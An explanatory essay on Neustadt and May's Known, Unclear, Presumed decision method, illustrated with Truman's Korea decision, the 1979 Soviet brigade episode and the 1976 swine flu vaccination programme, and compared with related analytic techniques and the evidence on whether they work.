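# Neustadt and May's Known, Unclear, Presumed method and its use in AI policy decisions

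## What Known, Unclear and Presumed mean

Known, Unclear, Presumed (K/U/P) is a procedure for officials who have to decide quickly. Before anyone proposes an option, the officials or their staff write three lists: what they know about the situation, what is unclear, and what they are presuming. The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May described it in *Thinking in Time* (1986), a book on how American presidents and their advisers had used history, often badly. They called it a mini-method, a short procedure that busy staff can remember and use at short notice.

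### The course behind the book

Neustadt had served on Harry Truman's White House staff and became what Harvard's Belfer Center called "the leading analyst of the American presidency". May wrote on the history of foreign policy. At Harvard's Kennedy School of Government they taught a course called Uses of History to mid-career public officials such as legislators, ambassadors and military officers. In 1980 the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, gave the school $500,000 to expand the course and help start similar ones at other policy schools, according to Barrett's *NEH Allocates $500,000 To K-School*.

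The students knew surprisingly little history, according to a review of the book in The New York Review of Books, yet they constantly used historical analogies to support decisions they already believed to be right. Neustadt and May regarded thinking historically as a reflex, according to the Harvard Kennedy School's account of the course. They wanted officials to notice and control it, but did not expect to break the habit.

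Neustadt and May wanted to correct more than bad analogies. Donato (2024) writes in *A Framework for Foresight* that in the decades they studied, debate too often jumped straight to what to do. Officials gave little attention to how the situation had come about, and time pressure pushed them to act. Neustadt and May called this the "usual way" of deciding and broke it down into six tendencies: officials act before examining the situation, rely on fuzzy analogies, ignore an issue's past, leave their basic presumptions unexamined, stereotype people and organisations, and fail to see a choice as one step in a historical sequence. K/U/P mainly counters the rush to act and the failure to examine presumptions.

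### The three lists

Known covers what the evidence in hand establishes at the time of the decision. It excludes facts that historians prove ten years later and facts in a file that nobody has opened.

Unclear covers matters that bear on the decision and that the officials recognise as unsettled. They can leave out open questions that would make no difference to their choice.

The Presumed list holds what decision-makers treat as true without having established it. Many presumptions turn out to be right, and officials often hold them with complete confidence, so the three lists do not form a scale from certain through probable to doubtful. If an official says "I'm 60 per cent sure", the matter goes under Unclear, because the official has recognised a doubt. An official who never thought to attach a number is more likely to be presuming.

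In *Reasoning from History*, the syllabus for a later version of the course, May, Neustadt and Zelikow (1996) told students to separate what is "taken for granted" from what is known or "simply unclear". This wording bases the distinction on how people treat a claim. A few lines later they wrote "unknown" instead of "unclear". "Unclear" is the better word, because a question can be unclear when there is plenty of evidence but it conflicts.

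### Drawing up the lists

Neustadt and May hoped the lists would become standard staff practice, so an aide usually writes them for the person who must decide. Donato notes that the aide writes from the decision-maker's standpoint. This changes what goes on each list. The aide records the president's presumptions, including those the aide thinks foolish, and a fact that one adviser knows is not yet Known if the president is unaware of it. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, John F. Kennedy remarked that the Soviet move was as if the United States had suddenly begun putting medium-range missiles in Turkey, which would be dangerous. "Well we did, Mr. President," answered McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser. *Thinking in Time* quotes the exchange, which also appears in *7 Ways You Can Use History Without Fucking Up* (2015), a blog summary of the book.

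The aide draws up the three lists before anyone discusses options. The lists are narrower than a general briefing because they include only what distinguishes the present from an earlier moment, when nobody thought a decision was necessary. The aide asks what has changed since then, or seems to have changed, and sorts those changes into Known, Unclear and Presumed. This shows why anyone is calling for action now and how well supported the reasons are. If the reasons are all presumed, the decision-maker ought to find that out early.

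Neustadt and May ask that the objective have something to do with the factors that force action, and that decision-makers be aware of it when it does not. In their experience, people who debate what to do without much thought about why can easily settle on goals with no clear relation to the matter at hand. They reason that if the earlier situation was tolerable, "one possible objective is to put it back the way it was" (page 38 of the book, in a passage that *7 Ways You Can Use History Without Fucking Up* reproduces).

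### Korea, June 1950

On 25 June 1950 the American ambassador in Seoul got a call from his deputy, who said communist forces were attacking along the front. North Korea's invasion of the South surprised both the South Koreans and the Americans, according to *Korea and the Thirties (B)* (Bennett, 1980), a teaching case that Neustadt supervised six years before the book came out. Within a week Truman had committed American air, naval and ground forces.

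K/U/P did not exist in 1950. An aide who had it and was writing for Truman in those first days might have produced something like this:

| Known | Unclear | Presumed |
|---|---|---|
| North Korean forces have crossed the 38th parallel, the line between the two Koreas. | Can the South Korean army hold without American troops? | Moscow is behind the attack. |
| The attack took Seoul and Washington by surprise. | Would the Soviet Union or China fight if the United States did? | Communist leaders behave as the dictators of the 1930s behaved. |
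| In 1949 the National Security Council endorsed the view that Korea had little strategic value. | Does the attack stand alone, or will another follow elsewhere? | If South Korea falls, they will attack countries closer to America. |
| | | Europeans will lose heart if America does nothing. |

The last entry under Known would have been awkward, because the council, with Truman in the chair, had endorsed a Joint Chiefs of Staff recommendation that called committing American forces in Korea "ill-advised". The entry would have recorded only that officials had reached this view, not that it was right, and the view may have rested on presumptions of its own. But once it was on the list, someone would have had to ask what had changed since 1949, other than Korea's location, which was the same. May had years earlier distinguished "calculated" policy, which officials reach by weighing costs and gains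 in the particular case, from "axiomatic" policy, which they derive from a principle they no longer question. The 1949 view of Korea was calculated, and in June 1950 an axiom replaced it.

The axiom came from the 1930s. In his memoirs Truman likened the communists' conduct in Korea to that of "Hitler, Mussolini, and the Japanese" ten to twenty years earlier. The comparison implied that a central will was behind the attack, that concessions would encourage more aggression, that early firmness would have stopped the aggressors of the 1930s, and that it would stop this one. Each belief belongs under Presumed as a separate entry, where someone can examine it. The New York Review of Books noted that none of Truman's advisers questioned whether the analogy applied. Spelling out the beliefs helps even before anyone looks for evidence. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* argues of the war in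 Ukraine that the explicit claim that the determining factors are the same and the differences unimportant is much harder to defend than the remark that the situation is like Munich.

Suspicion of Moscow was reasonable and widely held. *The United States and the Causes of War* (Ellis, 2026) describes how the American government saw the invasion as Soviet-backed expansion, although the war began as a civil war. Soviet documents that became available decades later show that Stalin approved the North Korean plan in the spring of 1950, so the first presumption in the table was at least partly correct. It was still a presumption, because Truman did not have those documents. Stalin's approval also does not establish that he was following Hitler's course, the belief that made Korea seem so urgent.

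Neustadt and May thought Truman was right to intervene but criticized his objective. If the reason for acting was that an army had crossed a border, the matching objective was to push it back and restore the border, which the League of Nations had failed to do for the victims of aggression in the 1930s. Truman's forces did that by the autumn and then continued into North Korea. China had warned that it would enter the war. The warning was Known, but Washington acted on the belief that it was a bluff, which was only Presumed. Chinese troops drove the Americans back to the 38th parallel, and the fighting went on until 1953.

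According to The New York Review of Books, the book suggests that the lists, together with a comparison of likenesses and differences with the 1930s, might have prevented this. There is room for doubt, because the same review describes a president who was falling in the polls, whom Republicans accused of "losing" China, and who could not resist showing that Democrats could roll communism back. A list of presumptions does not remove that kind of motive. Lists from June would also have been out of date by October, and someone would have had to redo them in the middle of a victory. Still, a written objective from June would probably have let Truman's advisers see how far past it they were going.

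### Hard cases at the borders

The Korean entries are fairly easy to sort. A 1979 episode, also from the book, is a better test of the borders between the categories. That July, a senator told President Carter of rumours that the Soviet Union had combat troops in Cuba, in breach of 1962 agreements. Satellite photographs confirmed that Soviet units were there. Politicians demanded their withdrawal, and support fell for SALT II, the arms treaty that Carter wanted the Senate to ratify. Old files then showed that the unit had almost certainly been in Cuba since 1962 and that no agreement covered it. Kennedy had asked for the troops to leave, the Soviets had balked, and he had let the matter drop.

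The photographs were a sound measurement, but people concluded too much from them. They showed that Soviet troops were in Cuba in the summer of 1979 but not when the troops had arrived, and the crisis depended on the arrival date. In such a case, the measurement goes under Known, with its date and the conditions in which it was made. Any extension of it to other times, places or populations goes under Unclear if the officials have noticed that they are extending it, and under Presumed if they have not. In 1979 nobody asked when the troops had arrived, so their recent arrival was a presumption.

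Expert consensus is harder to classify. The fact that experts agree can go under Known, but what they agree on does not necessarily belong there. May and colleagues gave a whole class to "shared presumptions", the stories and public myths that a society takes for granted. Presumptions are mostly harder to notice when they are shared, as when Truman's advisers were unanimous about the 1930s. But a president cannot personally check the evidence for every scientific finding, and if an aide puts all expertise under Presumed, the Known list will be nearly empty and the exercise useless. A workable rule is to ask the experts what observations their agreement rests on, and whether they made those observations separately or are repeating one another. If they can answer, the finding goes under Known to the extent that the observations support it. If there is no time to ask, it goes under Presumed,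 because the officials are taking it on trust.

Staff can also move a presumption into Known through wording alone, even unintentionally. "Photographs show a Soviet brigade in Cuba" is a Known. "The Soviet Union has introduced a brigade into Cuba" adds a presumption, because "has introduced" implies that the brigade arrived recently, which nobody had checked. Advocates do this on purpose. In 1965 Bundy sent Lyndon Johnson a nine-page memorandum on whether France's defeat in Vietnam was a useful analogy for America's position there. Among the differences he listed was that France had opposed reform while the United States supported "noncommunist revolution". He stated this as fact, although it was one of the beliefs in dispute. Sorting statements into three lists does not prevent such drafting. An obvious precaution is to write the supporting evidence beside each Known and have somebody other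 than the drafter check the entry against it.

### Rumsfeld's known unknowns

Many readers will know a different three-part scheme from Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary. Asked at a Pentagon briefing in February 2002 about evidence linking Iraq to terrorist groups, he distinguished known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. The first two correspond closely to Known and Unclear. The third covers things that officials do not know and have not thought to ask about, and K/U/P has no list for those.

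Rumsfeld's scheme has no equivalent of Presumed. It sorts matters by whether officials know them and whether they are aware of not knowing them, so someone who confidently holds a false belief will file it among the known knowns. In 2002 many American officials treated it as settled that Iraq held stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found none after the 2003 invasion. The belief was neither a known unknown, since its holders saw no gap in their knowledge, nor an unknown unknown, since they had thought about the question at length. A Presumed list at least provides a category for such a belief, although an official still has to doubt the belief before writing it there.

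### The other mini-methods

K/U/P is one of nearly a dozen methods in the book. The most closely related is likenesses and differences, in which staff write two lists comparing the present case with a past one that someone has invoked. May advised that anyone who could not name at least three of each should keep talking. Neustadt and May would also have officials ask "What's the story?" instead of "What's the problem?". They called this Goldberg's rule, after a supermarket executive who asked his managers the same question. To answer it, staff draw a timeline of the issue as far back as it goes and ask the journalist's questions (who, what, when, where, why), which in 1979 would have turned up the date of the brigade's arrival. In placement, staff use the events that people and organisations have lived through to improve on a first stereotype of them. Staff turn to options only after they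 have written down the situation and its history. By then they can test the Presumed list with betting odds and by asking what new evidence would change their minds, which is known as Alexander's question.

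## How to test a presumption: the 1976 swine flu decision

Writing a presumption down does not test it. In March 1976 David Sencer, director of the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC), sent his superiors a nine-page memorandum urging the government to vaccinate all Americans against swine flu. He headed one list "Facts" and another "Assumptions", close to what Neustadt and May later recommended. The lists made little difference. When the cabinet secretary responsible asked how likely a pandemic was, a health official answered "Unknown". President Gerald Ford announced the programme eleven days after Sencer finished the memorandum.

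Neustadt and May have staff sort the Presumed list by kind and test it with betting odds and Alexander's question. In 1977 Joseph Califano, the new secretary of health, education and welfare, asked Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg to reconstruct the swine flu decision. Their official study, *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), already contains the arguments for odds and for Alexander's question, so the case illustrates the tests but is not independent evidence for them. Arthur Silverstein wrote *Pure Politics and Impure Science* to rebut the study, as Dehner (2012) notes in *Influenza*, a history of flu pandemics.

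### From Fort Dix to the halt in December

In January 1976 thousands of recruits arrived at Fort Dix, an Army training camp in New Jersey, and many fell ill. The state's chief epidemiologist, Martin Goldfield, bet the camp's senior doctor that they had influenza, and the doctor sent samples to the state laboratory to settle it. According to Dehner, eleven of nineteen samples tested positive. Seven were A/Victoria, the usual strain at the time, and the laboratory could not identify the other four. David Lewis, a nineteen-year-old private, then collapsed on a march and died. He also had the unknown virus, which CDC identified as swine flu. Experts believed that a virus of this type had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans.

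By early March, one man had died, thirteen had fallen sick and, judging from a sample of blood tests, as many as 500 recruits had been infected. Neustadt and Fineberg report that investigators searched the surrounding towns, other Army camps and foreign countries and found no other spread from person to person.

On 10 March Sencer chaired a meeting of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, the outside experts who advised CDC on vaccines. The manufacturers grew vaccine in eggs and would soon need more of them. After hours of discussion the members agreed that a pandemic was possible, that production should go ahead, and that someone should plan how to give the vaccine. They did not settle whether to use it if no more cases appeared, but three days later Sencer's memorandum combined manufacture and mass vaccination in one "go or no go" decision, due within two weeks. He offered four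 options, and in *Sencer Decides*, the study's chapter on this episode, Neustadt and Fineberg observe that he framed three of them for the reader to reject.

Vaccination began on 1 October. More than 40 million civilians received the vaccine, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. Doctors monitoring the programme then found a link between the vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often paralyses and sometimes kills, and the government suspended vaccination on 16 December. The pandemic never came. That alone does not make the decision wrong, because a danger with a one-in-ten chance of happening usually does not happen. A fair test of the decision has to use what officials could have known in March.

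### The three lists in March 1976

Nobody drew up K/U/P lists at the time. An aide writing in mid-March for David Mathews, Califano's predecessor and the secretary who received Sencer's memorandum, could have produced these:

| Known | Unclear | Presumed |
|---|---|---|
| Swine flu has killed one recruit at Fort Dix and made thirteen ill. Blood tests suggest that up to 500 caught it. | Has the virus died out, or is it spreading without visible illness? | A pandemic follows when a new strain appears. |
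| Searches have found no spread between people anywhere else. | Will it cause a pandemic next winter? | If swine flu spreads, it will be another 1918. |
| People under about 50 have no immunity from earlier infection. | How severe would the illness be? No laboratory test can tell. | Once an outbreak begins, it will be too late to start vaccinating. |
| Manufacturers need a decision within about two weeks. | | One dose will protect, and the states can vaccinate everyone in three months. |
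| | | Vaccinating everyone carries no risk worth weighing. |

Severity appears twice, under Unclear and in the entry on 1918. The committee's members regarded it as an open question. They expected antibiotics to hold down deaths, and they knew the virus had been mild when people last caught it in the 1920s. But when Mathews and his staff heard about the virus, they began telling one another family stories of 1918. The aide writes from Mathews's standpoint, so the aide lists Mathews's belief under Presumed and the question his experts had left open under Unclear. Mathews can then see that the two conflict.

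Sencer sorted less strictly and listed among his facts the claim that severe epidemics or pandemics recur about every ten years. This was a theory, and Neustadt and Fineberg wrote that it rested on "rather scanty evidence". It also didn't fit 1976 especially well. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading influenza specialist, had just argued in The New York Times for an eleven-year cycle, which pointed to 1979. Two other doctors, who thought that old strains returned in sequence, had expected a swine-like virus between 1985 and 1991.

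An aide can find out which presumptions a decision depends on by removing them one at a time. The 1976 decision depended on both "another 1918" and "too late to start vaccinating". Without the first, there would still have been a good case for making vaccine, but a much weaker one for injecting 213 million people in three months. Without the second, the government could have ordered vaccine in March and decided in the autumn whether to use it.

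### Maybes, truths and if/then claims

Neustadt and May sort presumptions into "maybes", "truths" and "if/then" theories, labels that *7 Ways You Can Use History Without Fucking Up* takes from their book. May and colleagues told their students that such distinctions were as essential as separating the presumed from the known. Staff use the labels to decide what to do with each entry.

A maybe is a factual claim that someone could check. One maybe was that a single dose would protect everyone, and difficulties over children's doses later helped to delay the programme. Another was that ordinary contracts would deal with the manufacturers' legal liability. Mathews accepted casual assurances that they would, but Congress eventually had to pass a law. The remedy for a maybe is to send someone to find out, if there is time.

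A truth is a conviction that its holder will not give up for evidence, often because it expresses a value. Reuel Stallones, a public health dean on the committee, summed up the case for acting: "if we believe in preventive medicine we have no choice". He later explained his logic to Neustadt and Fineberg as a table with four cells. If there is a pandemic, a programme serves public health, and having no programme does avoidable harm. If there is no pandemic, nothing is lost with or without a programme. The odds make no difference to this argument, because any chance of a pandemic above zero favours the programme. A decision-maker can decide whether to share a truth, and can notice what it leaves out. Stallones's table shows no harm from a programme without a pandemic, although a vaccine might injure some of the healthy people who receive it.

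An if/then claim links a condition to a result, such as "if a new strain appears, a pandemic follows" or "if vaccination waits for an outbreak, it comes too late." Such claims usually rest on past cases, and scientists had closely observed only three pandemic years, 1918, 1957 and 1968. The claims still had some basis. Dehner stresses that researchers by the 1970s thought science had "cracked the code" of the virus, and that the Fort Dix outbreak fitted some of their predictive models. Mathews could not have judged those models himself, but he could have asked his experts how much they would bet on them.

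### What odds would you bet at?

Most members of the committee privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent, and Kilbourne thought one very likely. Nobody mentioned a number at the meeting, and the members told Neustadt and Fineberg these figures only afterwards.

Neustadt and Fineberg describe what happened next in *Cooper Endorses*, the chapter on how the plan reached the White House. A 2 per cent chance means odds of 49 to 1 against, and a 20 per cent chance 4 to 1 against. Sencer's memorandum described these unspoken odds as a "strong possibility". On 15 March, Mathews wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976", stating as certain a risk that most of the experts had thought unlikely five days earlier. He had also merged the chance that the virus would spread with the chance that it would be as deadly as in 1918.

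A number would have been harder to inflate, but the main reason to ask for one is that it can expose disagreement. When two advisers give different numbers, somebody can ask why, and each has to explain the basis for their estimate. If they use the same adjective, their disagreement can stay hidden. In the chapter *Reflections*, for example, one expert expects a mild pandemic and another sees a remote chance of a severe one, and both recommend vaccination without finding out that they disagree.

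Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, were proud of refusing to give numbers. Doctors of their generation thought it unprofessional to present a guess as a measurement, particularly to laymen, who might misunderstand it. The worry is reasonable, but Mathews badly misunderstood "unknown" too. He told Neustadt and Fineberg that it had to mean a probability greater than zero, and that this was enough for action. In *Thinking in Time*, Neustadt and May pass on a colleague's suggestion for getting a number from a hesitant expert. The official tells the expert that he is about to brief the press with the expert beside him, proposes a figure, and asks whether it is right. If the expert says no, the official proposes another.

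John F. Kennedy had a similar problem with the word "fair" in 1961. That February the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, reviewed a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro, and concluded that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success". According to a much-repeated account, an officer who worked on the review later said that "fair" had meant odds of about three to one against. The Chiefs' written conclusions give no odds, so the figure rests on later recollection, which cannot establish what the Chiefs collectively meant.

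The Chiefs did write that ultimate success required a sizeable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces, and that without either the Cuban army could eventually destroy the beachhead. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, a digest of its Cuba documents, ties the "fair chance" to significant local support within two days. Yet Richard Bissell, who ran the operation for the CIA, had decided the previous November to place "only minor reliance on any resistance force", in his words as quoted in the teaching case *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs*. Anyone who had asked the Chiefs and Bissell for odds, and then for reasons, would probably have found that they were counting on different things. The exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs in April, no uprising followed, and Castro's forces defeated them within three days.

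### Alexander's question

Russell Alexander, a professor of public health at the University of Washington, was the committee member most inclined to wait. He thought doctors should be conservative about putting foreign material into the human body, especially when 200 million people were involved. Harold Schmeck of The New York Times, who observed the meeting, remembered him asking at what point in the preparations or the progress of the disease they would stop preparing to immunise everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead. Nobody answered. Alexander was a mild man and did not make a speech, and other members vaguely recalled him saying something about stockpiling.

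The general question, "What new evidence would change your mind?", owes more to Neustadt than to Alexander. In *Reflections*, he and Fineberg expand it to ask what evidence, about which things, would make officials change course, when and why, and what they would do instead. A useful answer therefore names an observation, a date and an alternative. In March 1976, such an answer might have been to keep the vaccine in storage if doctors found no second outbreak by the end of the Southern Hemisphere's winter, start vaccinating at once if they found one, and vaccinate only people at high risk if the cases were all mild. An adviser who cannot name anything that would change the recommendation is treating the presumption as a truth, and the decision-maker ought to know that.

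Stockpiling would have separated the decision to manufacture the vaccine from the decision to vaccinate people, and only manufacture had the two-week deadline. Sencer and his staff had discussed the idea the day before the meeting. They dismissed it because a vaccinated person needs two weeks to become immune, while an infected person falls ill within days. Air travellers could also carry the virus across the country before clinics were ready. Officials called this "jet spread". When a White House aide later suggested stockpiling, the phrase was enough to make the aide drop the idea.

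There was also a political reason. One federal health official described to Sencer what people would say after a deadly pandemic: "they made the vaccine, they put it in the refrigerator". Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director in the White House, saw no point in making the president decide twice, and worried that a president who held back would look like a "pennypincher".

The jet-spread argument was stronger than it looks in hindsight. In 1957 and 1968 the government had failed to get vaccine to Americans ahead of a pandemic, and a stockpile might have led to a third failure. Neustadt and Fineberg report that sceptical state officials later claimed they could have planned and vaccinated within two months if swine flu had reappeared, but by then nobody could test the claim. The claim that a stockpile would be used too late was an if/then claim that depended on how fast flu travels and how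 fast clinics can work, and officials could have debated those numbers in March. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer could have kept his whole plan and made the start of vaccination depend on a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

The missing answer mattered again in the summer. Officials reviewed the programme in June and July and continued it, although they had no new swine flu cases to report. The only condition Ford had mentioned in March was that a pandemic was possible. In July Cooper could still tell him that it was, so Ford had no stated ground for changing his mind.

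### Degrees of confidence

A critic could object that the three lists don't show how likely or well supported each item is. A 2 per cent chance and a 60 per cent chance of a pandemic both go under Unclear, and a presumption backed by a century of evidence goes in the same list as a hunch. Mathews could have read the table above without learning how worried his experts were.

Writing odds beside the entries fixes much of this, as long as each number applies to a single claim. Suppose an adviser gives a 2 per cent chance that swine flu will spread, and a 2 per cent chance that it will be as deadly as in 1918 if it does. The chance of another 1918 is then 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,500. If a colleague gives 20 per cent for each, the chance is 0.2 × 0.2, or 1 in 25. Both might have called the danger a possibility that nobody could neglect, even though their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred.

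The size of that gap affects what the government should do. If a pandemic would kill a million people, as Mathews said, and the vaccine would prevent every death, which is a generous assumption, vaccinating everyone would save an average of 400 lives at the lower odds and 40,000 at the higher odds. A side effect that killed two in every million people vaccinated would kill about 430 of the 213 million, cancelling the entire benefit at the lower odds but only about one per cent of it at the higher odds. This calculation leaves out deaths from milder pandemics, but it shows that Alexander's caution about foreign material was a strong argument at the low end of the committee's range and a weak one at the high end.

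Mathews cannot tell from the odds which adviser to believe. Averaging them gives him a figure that perhaps nobody holds and hides the reasons for the difference. He does better to find out what the two disagree about. If one thinks the virus is spreading unseen and the other thinks it has gone, the point is unclear, and more blood tests could help settle it. If they disagree about whether new strains always bring pandemics, three past cases will not settle the question. Agreement between them would not have settled it either. Neustadt and Fineberg warn that expert panels drift towards "group think", and they wanted scientists from outside the influenza field to check the reasoning.

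Some disagreement will remain after all this. Psychologists have since studied whether training makes such estimates more accurate, but in March 1976 Mathews had only two weeks. Because his advisers were so far apart, he could have looked for a plan that each could accept given their own estimate of the odds. Ordering the vaccine at once but using it only after a second outbreak comes close, although anyone who believed jet travel would spread the virus would have wanted a very low threshold for starting vaccinations.

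## How the method is taught and whether it works

Neustadt and May wanted officials to learn the three lists before a crisis, because an official like Mathews, with two weeks to decide, has no time for a course. Their students and colleagues have since brought the ideas to other schools. It is much harder to establish whether officials decide better as a result. The method's teachers argue for it mainly from experience and case histories, and psychologists have run experiments on similar techniques.

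### In the classroom

Philip Zelikow, a historian and former diplomat who directed the 9/11 Commission, took the Harvard course in the early 1980s. At a public event that the Hoover Institution published as *"Lessons" of the Past?* (2025), he recalled that students worked through thick files of documents on a single decision, such as American intervention in Vietnam, and then discussed how well the people involved had chosen. He said they read few broad histories.

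By 1996 Zelikow was teaching alongside May and Neustadt. In the syllabus that May and colleagues wrote that year, four of the 24 sessions dealt with presumptions. For the first, students read 14 State Department documents and picked out Lyndon Johnson's critical presumptions in the summer of 1965, when he committed the United States to a ground war in Vietnam. They also had to notice how past events had influenced these presumptions. A weakness of the exercise is that students know how the war ended, so they will find the mistaken presumptions easily and may overlook the correct ones.

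The final exercise avoided this problem. There was a presidential election that semester, so students studied earlier changes of administration and wrote advice for the coming one before anyone knew how it would go.

Daniel Sargent, who wrote his doctorate under May, now teaches history for policymakers at Berkeley's Goldman School of Public Policy. He has students highlight every use of history in the day's New York Times. This trains them to notice historical claims, which they must do before they can sort them. Harvard's Belfer Center also keeps a public *Resources* page of applied history readings for teachers and students.

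Donato, a captain in the Army Reserve, sees a likeness between Neustadt and May's methods and parts of the standard planning process that Army officers already learn, and he wants to build the historical methods into official procedures. Military schools have little time to add material, though. Blankshain and Stigler (2020), in *Applying Method to Madness*, describe ten-month master's programmes in which a class may include both a student with a doctorate in social science and an engineer who has been out of school for decades. They would teach these students to judge causal claims, for example that sanctions will change a government's behaviour. In Neustadt and May's method that claim is an if/then presumption, but an officer who has labelled it as one still needs to know how to check it.

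### Zelikow's template

Zelikow (2019), in *To Regain Policy Competence*, argues that American policymaking has deteriorated since the mid-twentieth century, partly because officials have lost the habit of careful written staff work. He compares policy work to engineering, where students memorise the steps of a design process and carry them on a wallet card. He offers officials three steps: assessment, design and implementation.

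Assessment covers what officials think is going on, what they care about, and whether they can do anything about it. Zelikow lists K/U/P ("distinguishing what is known, unknown, and presumed") among the tools for this step, along with scenarios and probabilities. In a note, he traces his elements of good assessment to *Thinking in Time* and to the way he, Neustadt and May later taught its ideas.

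In the design step, officials define success concretely, explain why they expect their chosen means to achieve it, and lay out who will do what and when. Zelikow's example is the Trump administration's tariffs on China. In September 2019 he could not tell whether their purpose was to bring the two economies back together on fairer terms or to separate them, and each purpose needed a different plan. Neustadt and May similarly asked that an objective fit the reasons for acting.

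During implementation, officials use what they learn to revise the earlier steps. K/U/P on its own has no such step, so nothing prompts an aide to redo outdated lists.

Zelikow's own history suggests a limit to what such methods can do. He admires the Vietnam policy papers of the 1960s as long, detailed and rigorous, but thinks the decisions were bad. Johnson also had advisers who challenged the presumptions behind the war. The New York Review of Books recounts that Vice-President Hubert Humphrey warned him in February 1965 that political opposition would "steadily mount" if the war escalated. George Ball, the under secretary of state, thought the lesson of Korea was to avoid a long, limited war. Few people listened to Humphrey, who had a reputation as a poor team player, and better lists of what was known, unclear and presumed would not have solved that.

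### The key assumptions check

American intelligence analysts have their own procedure, called the key assumptions check. A 2009 CIA handbook, *A Tradecraft Primer*, sets out four steps. First, analysts write down their current conclusion. Second, they list every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the conclusion to hold. Third, they challenge each premise. Fourth, they keep only the premises essential to the conclusion and consider what information would undermine them, which is close to Alexander's question.

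The handbook's example is the hunt for a sniper who shot people around Washington in October 2002. Investigators believed they were looking for a white man, acting alone, in a white van. The killers were a man and a seventeen-year-old boy, both black, in a blue car. In K/U/P terms, it was Known that witnesses had reported a white van, and Presumed that the sniper was in it.

The main difference is that an analyst starts with a conclusion and works backwards, while an aide using K/U/P starts with the situation, before anyone has proposed an answer. Every premise on the analyst's list therefore matters to the conclusion. The aide may waste time on presumptions that turn out not to matter, but can also catch one that limits which answers people think of.

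The key assumptions check has no list of facts or open questions, so analysts may not notice how little they know. It also covers the analysts' beliefs about the world, not the decision-maker's aims or political fears. Checking CDC's assumptions about the virus would not have revealed Paul O'Neill's worry about how Ford would look, but an aide could have put that worry on a Presumed list written for Ford. K/U/P, however, has no step for working out which presumptions a recommendation depends on. The two would probably work well in sequence, with K/U/P first and the key assumptions check after someone has made a recommendation.

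### Former students and famous cases

Andrew Erdmann, another of May's doctoral students, joined the State Department's policy planning staff in 2001. At the Hoover event he said he took "really practical stuff" from May. One example was May's essay on how the official Paul Nitze had manoeuvred a major Cold War strategy paper, NSC 68, through the bureaucracy. Another was placement, which Erdmann applied to the intelligence officers he worked with. He wanted to know whether they had served in Iraq or Afghanistan, because officers who had served there approached problems differently from those who had stayed in Washington.

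This is believable, but it is weak evidence. Erdmann was praising a teacher he admired, at an event about that teacher's legacy, and graduates who found the course useless had little reason to attend. His examples also support placement and the study of bureaucracies more than they support the three lists.

The book's main success story, the Cuban missile crisis, took place about a quarter of a century before Neustadt and May published their methods. Kennedy and his advisers questioned their analogies and presumptions, and Donato sees the methods at work there. If so, Kennedy's team used them without the book. Zelikow's explanation is that Kennedy had been a junior naval officer in the Second World War and came out of it believing that senior commanders usually get things wrong. An aide cannot easily give a president that kind of scepticism by writing out what is known, unclear and presumed.

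It is also hard to know whether a presumption caused a decision at all. *Statecraft, Decision-Making, and the Varieties of Historical Experience* (Inboden, 2013) looks at George H. W. Bush before the Gulf War. On 31 December 1990, Bush wrote to his children asking how many lives might have been saved if force had replaced appeasement earlier. The memory of Munich may have persuaded him to fight, or it may only have led him to build a broad coalition, given him a way to win over the public, or justified a decision he had already made on other grounds. The letter is consistent with all four. If Munich was only a justification, an aide who exposed the weakness of the analogy would have changed Bush's speeches but not his policy. The same could be true of Truman's analogy to the 1930s.

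Blankshain and Stigler explain that settling such questions would require two histories that are identical except for the factor under study. Nobody can rerun 1950, but a researcher could give the same file to forty teams, have half of them write the three lists, and count how many of the file's hidden presumptions each team noticed. This would test whether the lists help people notice presumptions, as their inventors hoped, but not whether presidents would act on them.

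### Experiments on related techniques

Zelikow's evidence that training can improve judgement comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study that an American intelligence research agency funded from 2011 to 2015. More than 25,000 people made over a million predictions about world events. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) compared forecasters who had taken a training course with others who had not. The course took less than an hour and covered topics such as considering how often similar events had happened before. The researchers scored each forecast by the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower scores were better. A forecast of 70 per cent for an event that then happened scored (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. Over four years, the trained group's scores were between 6 and 11 per cent better than the untrained group's.

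That is a good result for an hour of training, but only part of it applies to K/U/P. The forecasters answered questions that somebody else had written, each with a deadline and a clear answer. The problem in 1979 was that nobody had asked when the Soviet brigade arrived in Cuba, and skill at estimating probabilities would not have helped until someone did.

Zelikow himself now doubts that probabilities are much use in policy. At the Hoover event, he gave the example of 300 similar cases, 63 per cent of which turned out one way. In his view, officials can use that figure to predict the overall pattern in the next 300 cases but can't reliably predict the 301st, and every policy problem is a 301st case. This goes too far, because an official who knew nothing else about the case would do well to start from 63 per cent, and the forecasters in the Good Judgment Project were putting numbers on single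 events. His better argument is that officials are trying to change the odds, so a president who hears that war is 63 per cent likely still has to find out what might prevent it.

An experiment on analysis of competing hypotheses, a technique that intelligence agencies teach, was less encouraging. Analysts using the technique draw a grid and mark how well each piece of evidence fits each possible explanation. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, gave a probability problem to 50 analysts, half of whom had just learned the technique and used it. Those analysts were slightly less accurate than the other half. K/U/P is simpler and doesn't produce probabilities, so it might do better or worse, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a procedure works because it sounds sensible.

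### Is it too obvious, or too easy to fake?

A reviewer in The New York Review of Books conceded that the advice "may sound banal", but added that most useful advice is banal. The reviewer also wondered whether Neustadt and May were asking enough of officials, though both men knew that a decision-maker in a crisis might spend no more time on their advice than on his morning exercises.

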